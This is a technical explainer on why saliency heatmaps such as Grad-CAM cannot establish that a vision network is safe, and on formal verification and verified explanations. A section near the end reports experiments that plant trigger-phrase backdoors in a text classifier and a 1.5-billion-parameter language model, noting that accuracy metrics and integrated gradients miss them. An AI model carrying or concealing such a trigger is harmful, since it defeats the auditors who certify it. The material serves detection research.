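| Meaning of "decisive" | Head | Legs | Crossing | Methods that address it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small change there alters the score | No | Yes | Yes | Plain gradients |
| The region contributed to the score | 4 points | 2 points | 1 point | Integrated gradients, LRP, SHAP |
| Removing it changes the decision | Yes, the score falls to 3 | No, 5 remain | No, 6 remain | Occlusion, edits that flip the decision |
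| It suffices alone | No, it gives 4 | No, it gives 2 | No, it gives 1 | Tests that show the network only that region |

The evidence from the head is saturated, so plain gradients leave the head blank even though it contributed more than the other two regions combined. Integrated gradients assign it the full 4 points.

The last two meanings also differ. Without the head, the network misses the pedestrian, but the head alone is not enough. If the network needed only 3 points, the head's 4 points would be enough alone, and the network would still detect the pedestrian without the head because the legs and crossing provide 3. Occlusion measures only how far the score drops, so an engineer has to compare the remaining score with the threshold to learn whether the decision changes.

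Some CAM-style methods also work by removing or isolating evidence. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) defines several of them. Ablation-CAM removes a pattern everywhere it occurs rather than a region of the image. Opti-CAM searches for the weighted sum of feature maps that gives the highest score when used as a mask on the image. It comes closest to testing which region suffices alone.

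Grad-CAM comes closest to measuring contribution, but its gradients measure only the effect of small changes. If the example network had one feature map for each region, with the same gradient throughout each map, Grad-CAM would give the legs 2, the crossing 1 and the head 0. The heatmap would leave the head blank, even though the head is the only region whose removal makes the network miss the pedestrian.

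### From the right object to the right reason

Sämann and colleagues expect experts to find errors in a network by examining its heatmaps. They give the hypothetical example of a detector that relies on only some parts of a pedestrian and so fails when those parts are hidden. The network above behaves this way. When an umbrella hides the head, the score drops to 3 and the network misses the pedestrian. When a parked car hides the legs, the score is 5, which is just enough for a detection.

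The example also shows why heat on the right object doesn't mean the network decides for the right reason. A contribution map would place 6 of the 7 points on the pedestrian, so a reviewer who checks only whether the heat falls on the object would approve it. To find the weakness, the reviewer has to notice how much depends on the head, then cover the head and run the network again.

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest et al., 2025) uses agreement between a heatmap and a visible defect as evidence. (ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is a British principle for deciding when a risk is small enough.) The paper's network sorts X-ray images of welds into three kinds of defect and "no anomaly". In a test on 246 images, it recognised all 60 welds with "lack of penetration", which appears as a dark line where weld metal is missing. For one of these welds, a plain gradient map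 and a Grad-CAM map both highlighted the line, which the paper counts as "evidence towards the model's valid decision process".

A heatmap that highlights the dark line in the X-ray is some evidence that the network did not rely on, say, a mark in the corner. The strength of this evidence depends on whether a network with a bad decision rule would produce a different map. A network that treated every dark line as a defect, including harmless ones, would probably highlight the same place. Di Francesco and colleagues also changed the image step by step until the network's answer became "no anomaly", and found changes along the dark line. This second test examines the decision itself, but it also covers only one image.

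They add that a mismatch between the map and engineers' expectations would call for a risk assessment, since the network might have found a new feature or might generalise poorly. A mismatch is often more useful than a match because it gives engineers something specific to investigate.

Another reason for caution is that some methods highlight conspicuous things, such as a dark line, whatever the network has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark helped to identify dogs. In the second, half the images of each animal had the watermark, so it was useless as a clue. The third had no watermarks.

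Networks trained on the first version did use the watermark. Their performance, measured on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. Yet in the heatmaps, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance in all three groups of networks. If heatmaps reflected what a network had learned, the area should have received far more importance in the first group than in the others. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, but not Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps may behave differently.

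Developers can even train a network to produce maps that cover the object. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed small pictures of clothing on unrelated backgrounds and added shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. One shortcut was a coloured square in the corner. They then compared two ways of making networks rely on the clothing:

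| Training method | Effect on the maps or the network's behaviour | Gain in accuracy once the shortcut no longer helps |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise maps that do not match the object | Up to 14 percentage points more of the map's importance on the object | At most 1.6 percentage points |
| Also train on images showing only the object | More reliance on the object | Up to 4.8 percentage points |

The first method mostly improved how the maps looked. To measure behaviour directly, Dembinsky and colleagues showed the networks the object alone or the shortcut alone, then subtracted the accuracy on the shortcut from the accuracy on the object. An engineer could run the same test on the pedestrian image by showing the network the pedestrian without the crossing, then the crossing without the pedestrian.

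### How averaging can reverse the meaning of a hot spot

Grad-CAM can also mark a region that lowered the score. Suppose that the pedestrian image has a signpost at the top left and that one feature map responds to upright shapes. The later layers count an upright shape at the top left against "pedestrian" and an upright shape anywhere else in favour of it:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

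The average gradient is $(-1+1+1+1)/4=0.5$, so Grad-CAM gives the signpost a value of $0.5\times4=+2$. But its activation times its own gradient is $4\times(-1)=-4$. If the later layers just compute a weighted sum, the signpost lowered the score by 4 points. Averaging has already made the value positive, so ReLU does not remove it, and the final heatmap wrongly shows the signpost as evidence for a pedestrian.

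Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and proposed a method without the averaging step. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position before adding up the feature maps:

$$L^c_{\text{HiResCAM}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k\Big)$$

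In the example, the signpost's value is −4, which ReLU sets to zero, so the cell is blank. ODAM, which explains individual boxes from a detector, smooths the gradients and then uses the same product.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks whose last convolutional layer leads directly to a single fully connected layer. The score of such a network is

$$y^c=\sum_k\sum_{i,j}w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij}+b^c$$

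where $b^c$ is a constant. The gradient with respect to each activation is its weight $w^{c,k}_{ij}$, so the products in HiResCAM are the very terms that the network adds up. Before ReLU, each cell of the heatmap equals that position's contribution to the score. Grad-CAM replaces the weights for each feature map with their average, so its cells generally do not.

The proof does not cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, so neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee there. In classifiers with the pooling step that CAM requires, such as the widely used ResNets, the two methods produce identical maps from the last convolutional layer.

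People can also find the less accurate map more convincing. Draelos and Carin showed online workers pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 image-class combinations, from a network for which HiResCAM is exact and Grad-CAM is not. When the class was "person", the workers judged Grad-CAM's map to be more focused on the person in 65% of their answers and HiResCAM's in 22%.

For this reason, Draelos and Carin reject the common practice of grading explanation methods by how well their maps overlap with the object. Overlap is informative only when a proof already shows that the maps are correct. It then measures how much the network relies on the object, not how good the method is.

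### Heat on regions the network cannot see

Because of averaging, Grad-CAM can place heat even at positions that the later layers ignore. Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied this effect in networks that they had prevented from using part of the image.

They first analysed a small network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. Its weights were random, as they are before training, except that the weights connected to the lower half of the feature maps were zero. For a network with $V>20$ filters, they proved that the expected Grad-CAM value at position $(i,j)$ is at least

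$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2$$

where $h\times w$ is the size of the feature maps, $h'\times w'$ their size after pooling, $\tau$ the spread of the random weights and $m$ the patch of the image that the filter covers at that position. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, even in the half that cannot affect the score.

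A positive average is a modest result, because with random weights the weighted sum can be positive or negative, and ReLU discards the negative values that would offset the positive ones. The experiment with a trained network provides stronger evidence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16 so that its first fully connected layer ignored the bottom 9 of 14 rows in the last feature maps. Each cell in these maps depends on a large area of the image, so the network could still use most of the picture, but the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows had no influence on the output.

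The blinded network still classified images reasonably well. The correct class was among its top five for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% for a version without the restriction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues then prepared two sets of 100 images. Each image showed one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part. For each heatmap, they took the square root of the summed squared values in the invisible part and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map.

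| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For comparison, an evenly coloured map would score about 49%, because the invisible part covers 24% of the image and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. Grad-CAM put less heat there than this uninformative map would, but the correct value is zero. In a street scene, the same fault could place heat on a second pedestrian in a part of the image that the network cannot use.

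HiResCAM made the opposite error. It left the bottom 61% of the image blank, although only the bottom 24% had no influence. It correctly set the blank cells to zero, but some pixels beneath them can still affect the remaining cells through the convolutional layers. HiResCAM's proof applies to cells of the last feature maps, so it does not show that the pixels beneath a blank cell are irrelevant.

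### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Heatmaps would help engineers most by exposing problems they had not thought of. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that accuracy often cannot expose these problems, because test images tend to contain the same shortcuts as the training images. In a well-known success for heatmaps, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and researchers found that the watermark appeared mostly in that class. Clark and colleagues doubt that the highlighting shows the model relied on the watermark, since the methods in their own experiment highlighted watermarks anyway.

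In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods on networks that they had deliberately given a shortcut. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. A hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background served as the shortcut, a signal always linked to one class. The researchers called a network "spurious" if adding the signal to images of other classes made it choose the linked class more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM.

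They compared maps using a measure of visual similarity that gives identical images a score of 1. When an image of a hand contained the tag, the maps from spurious networks resembled a correct map of the tag, with scores from 0.65 to 0.81. For the blurred background, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21. The tag also caused false alarms, because the maps from normal networks, which ignored it, still resembled the correct map of the tag, with scores from 0.46 to 0.61.

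An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on such images, where very similar maps would give the engineer no warning. For hands, three methods had similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39, and guided backpropagation scored 0.75. They conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut, but they also describe scores between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity. The maps differed, and the scores don't measure whether a person could have learned anything from the difference.

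Their study with 200 people addresses that question. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and only some of them knew that the network might rely on a spurious signal. The median ratings for spurious networks were:

| Explanation shown | Participants without a warning | Participants with a warning |
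|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Heatmaps made people somewhat less willing to recommend a faulty network, but the typical participant still did not reject it. A warning did not change the median rating for heatmaps.

A heatmap cannot highlight something missing from the image. In an example from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch, so it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause on those images because the patch was not there. Likewise, if a detector relies on zebra crossings and misses a pedestrian on an ordinary stretch of road, no heatmap of that image can highlight the missing crossing. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*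 (2025) notes that some maps may fail to show a shortcut even when the network uses it consistently, which is a reason to analyse many maps together.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute part of the negative result. They show that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In the comparison on images without the signal, maps of pure noise scored 0.996 and ideal maps 0.991. They instead trained a second network to judge from an explanation whether the network being explained was spurious. For each type of shortcut, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on images of simple shapes and kept 30 of each for the final test. Using heatmaps, the second network was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, where guessing would give 50%. Even on images that belonged to the affected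 class but lacked the signal, it was right 84% to 90% of the time.

So heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut that people often miss. But the second network learned from examples of networks with that same shortcut. An engineer who does not know what the shortcut is has no such examples, and Cardozo and colleagues leave open how that engineer could use the information.

### Where the network looked, but not what it recognised

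Even a correct heatmap gives only a location. If it marks a pedestrian's head, the network may have recognised a face, a hat or just a round shape against a bright sky. The difference matters for safety because a detector that relies on faces may miss people who are walking away from the car.

Concept analysis looks for the missing "what" by connecting ideas that people can name, such as "eye", with a network's activations. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, adapts it to object detectors for automated driving. An engineer labels the eyes in a small number of images and trains a simple linear model to find them from the activations of one layer. The perception network itself stays unchanged. At its core, the linear model computes a weighted sum of feature maps, as Grad-CAM does:

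$$M^{\text{eye}}=\sum_k v_k A^k$$

Grad-CAM and the concept model differ in how they get their weights. Grad-CAM computes them from the gradients of a class score, whereas the concept model learns $v_k$ so that $M^{\text{eye}}$ is high where there are eyes. The list of learned weights serves as the network's representation of "eye".

Schwalbe uses such models to produce three kinds of evidence for a safety case. One shows whether the network encodes concepts that matter for the task, is insensitive to irrelevant ones such as a person's height, and represents related concepts similarly. Another is a simpler model, with rules people can read, that takes the concepts as inputs and imitates the network's outputs.

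For the third, Schwalbe checks the network against rules such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". If the concept model finds eyes where the detector reports no obstacle, the network may have overlooked a person. The check doesn't require labels for the new image, so it can also run while the vehicle is driving. In Schwalbe's experiments, it found a substantial number of errors.

A concept model shows that a layer contains information about eyes, but the later layers may not use it. TCAV, the concept method in Adebayo and colleagues' study, addresses this by measuring how the class score changes when the activations move in the direction of a concept. It therefore applies the first meaning of "decisive", sensitivity to a small change, to a concept instead of a region.

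Someone still has to choose the concepts that TCAV tests. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the hospital tag, the stripes and the blurred background, TCAV detected the first two but had trouble with the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist, the scores did not reveal that the network relied on a tag. A method called ACE is meant to avoid this dependence by cutting images into segments and grouping them into candidate concepts. In their trial, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

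## Why can a heatmap not prove that a network is safe?

Heatmaps and concept models describe a network's behaviour on images someone chose to examine. A proof of safety would also have to cover unexamined images, and it would need a definition of acceptable behaviour. A heatmap provides neither the coverage nor the definition. A safe network and a dangerous one can produce the same heatmaps on an entire test set.

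### What a proof has to show

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, define the task of formal verification with two conditions. The precondition $\phi_{\text{pre}}$ describes a set of inputs, and the postcondition $\phi_{\text{post}}$ describes acceptable outputs. For a network $f$, the property to prove is

$$\forall x:\quad x\models\phi_{\text{pre}}\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)\models\phi_{\text{post}}$$

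The property holds if every input that meets the precondition leads to an output that meets the postcondition. A verifier is a program that tries to prove this. It can prove the property, find a counterexample or stop without an answer. It is sound if every property it reports as proved holds, and complete if it always reaches an answer.

The most widely studied property is local robustness. Its precondition covers all images $x'$ in which no pixel value differs from a given image $x$ by more than $\epsilon$, and its postcondition requires the correct label $y$ to have the highest score:

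$$\forall x'\ \text{with}\ \max_i|x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon:\quad \arg\max_c f_c(x')=y$$

Even a tiny $\epsilon$ allows a vast number of images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are up to $3^{150{,}528}$ images, a number with more than 71,000 digits. Testing every image is impossible, so a proof has to cover the whole set at once.

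### One image and its immediate surroundings

Each heatmap covers only one image. Ordinary tests are limited in the same way, but each test has a right or wrong result, so a good sample supports a statistical estimate such as SMIRK's miss rate. A heatmap has no such result. Engineers could add a criterion, such as requiring at least half of the heat to fall on the pedestrian, but they would then be estimating how often the network meets that criterion, not how often it detects pedestrians.

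A gradient does not even describe the network's behaviour on similar images, unless they are similar enough. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, use a tiny network that makes this easy to check. It has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_3),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+x_2-x_3),\qquad s=h_1-4h_2$$

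The network chooses class 1 if $s$ is at least 0 and class 2 otherwise. For the input $(1,1,3)$, the first neuron outputs 5. The second neuron's sum is −3, which ReLU turns into 0, so $s=5$. The gradient of $s$ is $(2,0,1)$, so a gradient map would leave $x_2$ blank.

If the input changes to $(1,4,0)$, extending the gradient from the first input predicts a score of 2, and therefore class 1. But the second neuron now outputs 3, so the score is $2-4\times3=-10$ and the network chooses class 2. The gradient was exact while the second neuron stayed inactive, but it didn't show how far the inputs could move before that neuron became active.

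### No standard of correct behaviour

Grad-CAM produces a heatmap for whichever score the engineer selects. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign, Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for either "60 km/h" or "stop", and both heatmaps may cover the sign. The engineer therefore needs a label or a requirement to determine which answer is correct.

Formal verification also depends on knowing the correct answer. Nobody has a mathematical description of every image that contains a pedestrian, which is one reason researchers prove local robustness around individual labelled images. Some definitions of local robustness use the network's prediction on the original image instead of the correct label. Such a proof shows only that the prediction is stable, so a network that consistently misclassifies a stop sign could pass.

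### A feature that stays silent in every test

Two different networks can produce identical Grad-CAM heatmaps across the entire test set.

Suppose that a network computes its pedestrian score $y$ from the feature maps $A^1,\dots,A^K$ of the last convolutional layer. A second network is identical except for one additional feature map $B$, whose cells it adds to the score with a weight $W$:

$$y'=y(A^1,\dots,A^K)+W\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}$$

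Let $B$ be zero everywhere on every test image. The additional term is then zero, so both networks produce the same scores on the test set and have the same accuracy and miss rate.

The heatmaps match as well. The additional term does not depend on the old feature maps, so their gradients and their Grad-CAM weights $\alpha_k$ stay the same. The gradient for each cell of $B$ is $W$, which makes $W$ the Grad-CAM weight of the new map. But Grad-CAM multiplies this weight by activations that are all zero:

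$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k+W\,B\Big)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

This holds for any value of $W$, however large.

Suppose $B$ responds to the wheels of wheelchairs, $W$ is −5, and the test set contains no wheelchair users. The network reports a pedestrian if the score is positive, and a person's head raises the score by 2. When a wheelchair user appears on the road, the head still adds 2, but a wheel activates one cell of $B$ with a value of 1. The score is $2-5=-3$, so the network fails to detect the person.

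Even a heatmap of the failure would highlight only the head, because ReLU sets the wheel's negative value to zero. To see the wheel, the engineer would have to reverse the sign of the gradients.

Plain gradient maps can be identical too. Let each cell of $B$ be the output of a ReLU, $B_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_{ij})$, with $z_{ij}$ below zero on every test image. A ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs, so the chain rule gives

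$$\frac{\partial y'}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}+W\sum_{i,j}\underbrace{\mathrm{ReLU}'(z_{ij})}_{0}\,\frac{\partial z_{ij}}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}$$

LRP gives the same result, because the silent cells contribute nothing for it to pass back. Integrated gradients and random masking might give a different one, since they run the network on altered images and one of these images could activate the feature by chance.

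An attacker could plant such a feature on purpose, but ordinary training can create one too. For example, the training set might contain a few wheelchair users whom the annotators forgot to label, and the network might learn to treat wheels as evidence that an object is not a pedestrian. If the test set has no wheelchair users, neither the test results nor the heatmaps will show this.

Engineers can still use gray-box access to look for the problem, because the weight $W$ is visible in the gradients before Grad-CAM multiplies them by the activations. They could list the feature maps that have large weights but stay inactive throughout the test set, then search for images that activate them. The list would identify which filters to investigate, but not what each one responds to.

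### Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

The silent feature causes trouble on inputs unlike the test images. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attribution methods can also mislead people about how the network behaves close to the input they explain.

Their theorems apply to methods with two properties. A method is complete if its credits $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

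$$\sum_j\Phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}f(X)$$

The baseline can be a single black image or the whole training set. A method is linear if, whenever the network is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, the credit for an input depends only on that input's function and baseline. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Now suppose that an engineer wants to use the credits to decide between two hypotheses about what happens when one input changes by at most $\delta$. For example, does the score rise or fall as a pixel gets brighter? Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all networks that fit the hypothesis. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, whatever rule the engineer uses,

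$$\text{specificity}\le1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each and so does equally well.

A network with one input shows why. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients assign the input $x=2$ a credit of $f(2)-f(0)$. Consider three possible networks, each with a score of 0 at the baseline:

| Score as $x$ goes from 0 to 2 | Credit at $x=2$ | Effect of a small increase at $x=2$ |
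|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 2 | 2 | Score rises |
| Rises to 3 at $x=1.5$, then falls to 2 | 2 | Score falls |
| Rises to 2 at $x=1$, then falls to 0 | 0 | Score falls |

In each case, the score continues in the same direction just beyond $x=2$. The first two networks have the same credit but respond in opposite ways. The third has a credit of zero even though the input affects its score.

The proof makes two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary over a range wider than $\pm\delta$, and the baseline must include some values more than $\delta$ away from the input, so that the score can change between the baseline and the neighbourhood of interest. Second, the engineer must be choosing from a class of networks that can combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

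Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the problem is not limited to the awkward networks in their proof, which training might never produce. They analyse the simple curves $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution, and show that under certain baselines the attribution has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of them. They also trained ten networks on each of three standard image data sets and used attributions to predict what would happen when single pixels changed by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients, SHAP, plain gradients and two other local methods all performed about as well as guessing. Single pixels are a hard test, because most barely affect the output, and an engineer would usually ask about a larger region such as a pedestrian's head. The theorem extends to groups of inputs, but the image experiment did not test them.

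Some approaches escape the theorem. If the network is linear, the attributions are correct. Plain gradients reliably show the effect of sufficiently small changes, though the engineer may not know how small is small enough. Running the network many times also works. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the input, then $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

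$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five trials are enough to detect the effect of one pixel 92% of the time. For a patch of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 trials to exceed 90%. The number grows exponentially with the size of the patch, so this approach cannot cover a whole image.

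The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, because the values in its heatmap cells do not generally add up to the change in score. This does not count in Grad-CAM's favour, since the silent feature is a direct counterexample to it.

### What predictions alone cannot reveal

Test results can also miss problems, so these findings are not a reason for engineers to ignore a network's internals and rely on testing alone. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove a "separation theorem" about this limitation, using a construction much like the silent feature.

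They start with a sound model and an input $v$ that is zero in all the data used for certification. The sound model ignores $v$, while a compromised copy adds $Wv$ to its score:

$$s'(x)=s(x)+W\,v(x)$$

Both models give the same outputs on the certification data. Any measure based only on inputs, correct labels and outputs is therefore the same for both, including accuracy and calibration (how well stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers). A detector that uses only such measures would flag the sound model as often as the compromised one. However, the gradient with respect to $v$ is zero in the sound model and $W$ in the compromised one, so it distinguishes the two models even though $v$ never varies in the data.

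Shakhovska and colleagues checked this on a small synthetic problem with $W=8$. Both models were right 82% of the time on the certification data. When $v$ became active, the compromised model's accuracy fell to 41%. A second theorem covers an input that varies slightly instead of staying at exactly zero. The outputs then differ only slightly, but the gradients still differ by a large amount.

The theorem supports the use of internal evidence, but not every form of it. What an engineer can see depends on where the dangerous weight is and on how the explanation method uses the gradients:

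| Evidence from the test data | Weight on a dormant input | Weight on a feature map behind an inactive ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs and accuracy | No difference | No difference |
| Gradient at the input | Reveals $W$ | No difference |
| Integrated gradients from a zero baseline | No difference | No difference if the feature stays silent along the path |
| Gradient at the feature map | Does not apply | Reveals $W$ |
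| Grad-CAM heatmap | Does not apply | No difference |

Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM both miss the weight because they multiply gradients by a quantity that is zero here. For integrated gradients this is the distance from the baseline, and for Grad-CAM it is the activation. The raw gradients do show the weight, but multiplying them by zero removes it from the heatmap.

The theorem has other limits. Shakhovska and colleagues present the construction as proof that such a pair of models exists and do not claim that deployed models typically contain a dormant input. "Predictions alone" refers only to outputs on data like the certification data, so a tester who set $v$ to 1 would discover the fault without seeing any internals. Shakhovska and colleagues also score an explanation by comparing the model's sensitivities with a reference profile, which in the proof comes from the sound model.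 An auditor without a trusted reference would see a weight on $v$ and still have to decide whether it belongs there.

Their experiments with planted triggers had mixed results. In one, they added a rare phrase to some of the training messages for a simple text classifier, so that an attacker could later use the phrase to steer its answers. As they poisoned more messages, the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%. Accuracy on similarly poisoned validation data also rose, from 73% to 89%, so anyone monitoring accuracy would have been reassured. The model's explanation profile drifted from 0.10 to 0.18 on their scale. The drift tracked the attack but stayed below 0.20, the limit they use elsewhere in the paper for accepting a model.

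The other experiment used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Planting a trigger phrase in 20% of the training texts for one class produced an attack that succeeded 99% of the time. As expected from the table, neither the prediction measures nor integrated gradients revealed the trigger on clean inputs. Integrated gradients cannot attribute a prediction to a phrase that is absent from the text.

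### Explanations that come with a proof

A different family of methods combines explanation with formal verification. These methods look for a set of inputs that is enough to guarantee the network's answer. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, define such an "abductive explanation" as a set $\mathcal{X}$ of features, for example pixels, with

$$\forall x'\in\Omega(x):\quad\Big(\bigwedge_{i\in\mathcal{X}}x'_i=x_i\Big)\Rightarrow f(x')\models P$$

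Here $\Omega(x)$ is the set of permitted variations of the input, and $P$ is the required property, usually that the answer stays the same. As long as the pixels in $\mathcal{X}$ keep their values, $P$ is guaranteed to hold however the others vary within $\Omega(x)$. The definition adds this guarantee to one meaning of "decisive", that a region suffices alone, and makes that meaning precise.

The tiny network with three inputs has an explanation that can be checked by hand. For the input $(1,1,3)$, keeping $x_1=1$ and $x_3=3$ makes the second neuron's sum $x_2-4$. This is never positive because $x_2$ is at most 4, so the score remains 5 for every possible value of $x_2$. Keeping only $x_3=3$ is not enough, since the input $(0,4,3)$ gives −1. Keeping only $x_1=1$ fails too, as the input $(1,4,0)$ showed. The explanation $\{x_1,x_3\}$ is therefore minimal, meaning that neither feature can be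 dropped.

Kolárik and colleagues also derive a more general rule that whenever $x_1+x_3\ge4$, the second neuron stays inactive and the network chooses class 1. The gradient already assigned zero to $x_2$, but the rule also identifies the region where $x_2$ cannot affect the decision.

Optimal robust explanations also minimise a cost, such as the number of features. An Oxford thesis, *On the role of explainability and uncertainty in ensuring safety of AI* (2022), computes them with existing verifiers and uses them to debug models and repair explanations that lack guarantees.

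For images, *VeriX* (2022) introduced a method that goes through the pixels one at a time. At each step, a verifier checks whether the network's answer could change if the current pixel and all the pixels already left out of the explanation varied by up to $\epsilon$. If the answer cannot change, the method leaves the current pixel out too. Otherwise, it adds the pixel to the explanation. The verifier has to check the left-out pixels together because two pixels that are harmless alone can change the answer in combination.

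One call to the verifier per pixel takes a long time. Boumazouza and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, speed up the process by releasing many pixels at once. Their method FAME computes a linear upper limit on how far each rival class $i$ could get ahead of the current class $c$. It can release a set of pixels $\mathcal{A}$ if

$$\max_{i\neq c}\Big(\bar b^i+\sum_{j\in\mathcal{A}}c_{i,j}\Big)\le0$$

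where $\bar b^i$ is the rival's limit at the original image and $c_{i,j}$ is the most that pixel $j$ could add to it. Suppose that there is one rival with a limit of −3, and that three pixels could add at most 1, 1.5 and 2. The method can release the first two, because $-3+2.5$ is still negative, but not all three. The upper limits may be too cautious, so FAME can keep pixels that are actually irrelevant. It never releases a set that could change the answer.

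A road sign network raises another question, because some confusions are much more dangerous than others. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, let the user name a dangerous alternative, such as "60 km/h" for a stop sign. Their method, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they could push the network towards that alternative. It then searches for the longest list $\mathcal{A}$ of top-ranked pixels that can all vary by up to $\epsilon$ while

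$$l_{\text{stop},\mathcal{A}}>u_{60,\mathcal{A}}$$

where $l$ is a proven lower limit on the score for "stop" and $u$ a proven upper limit on the score for "60 km/h". The guarantee compares only these two classes, so the network might still switch to a third sign.

ViTaX suggests that gradients can be useful in a proof. A poor ranking can waste computing time or produce a less informative set of pixels, but it cannot produce a false guarantee, because the verifier checks the result independently. A heatmap could guide the search in the same way, even if it were inaccurate.

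### How large the networks and regions can be

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) applied their method FaVeX to a convolutional network with about 230,000 activations and 17.2 million weights. The table compares FaVeX's results with those of FAME on a network for traffic signs. It gives the permitted change as a share of the full brightness range.

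| Method and images | Permitted change per pixel | Average size of the explanation | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAME, traffic signs | 1% | 322 features | 7 seconds |
| FaVeX, handwritten digits | 25% | 457 of 784 pixels | 74 minutes |
| FaVeX, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 6% | 733 features | 109 minutes |

The times are not directly comparable, because the networks, computers and permitted changes differ. For the same traffic-sign network, VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX, took 185 seconds and kept 338 features. Boumazouza and colleagues also report the first formal explanations for a small ResNet, again on CIFAR-10.

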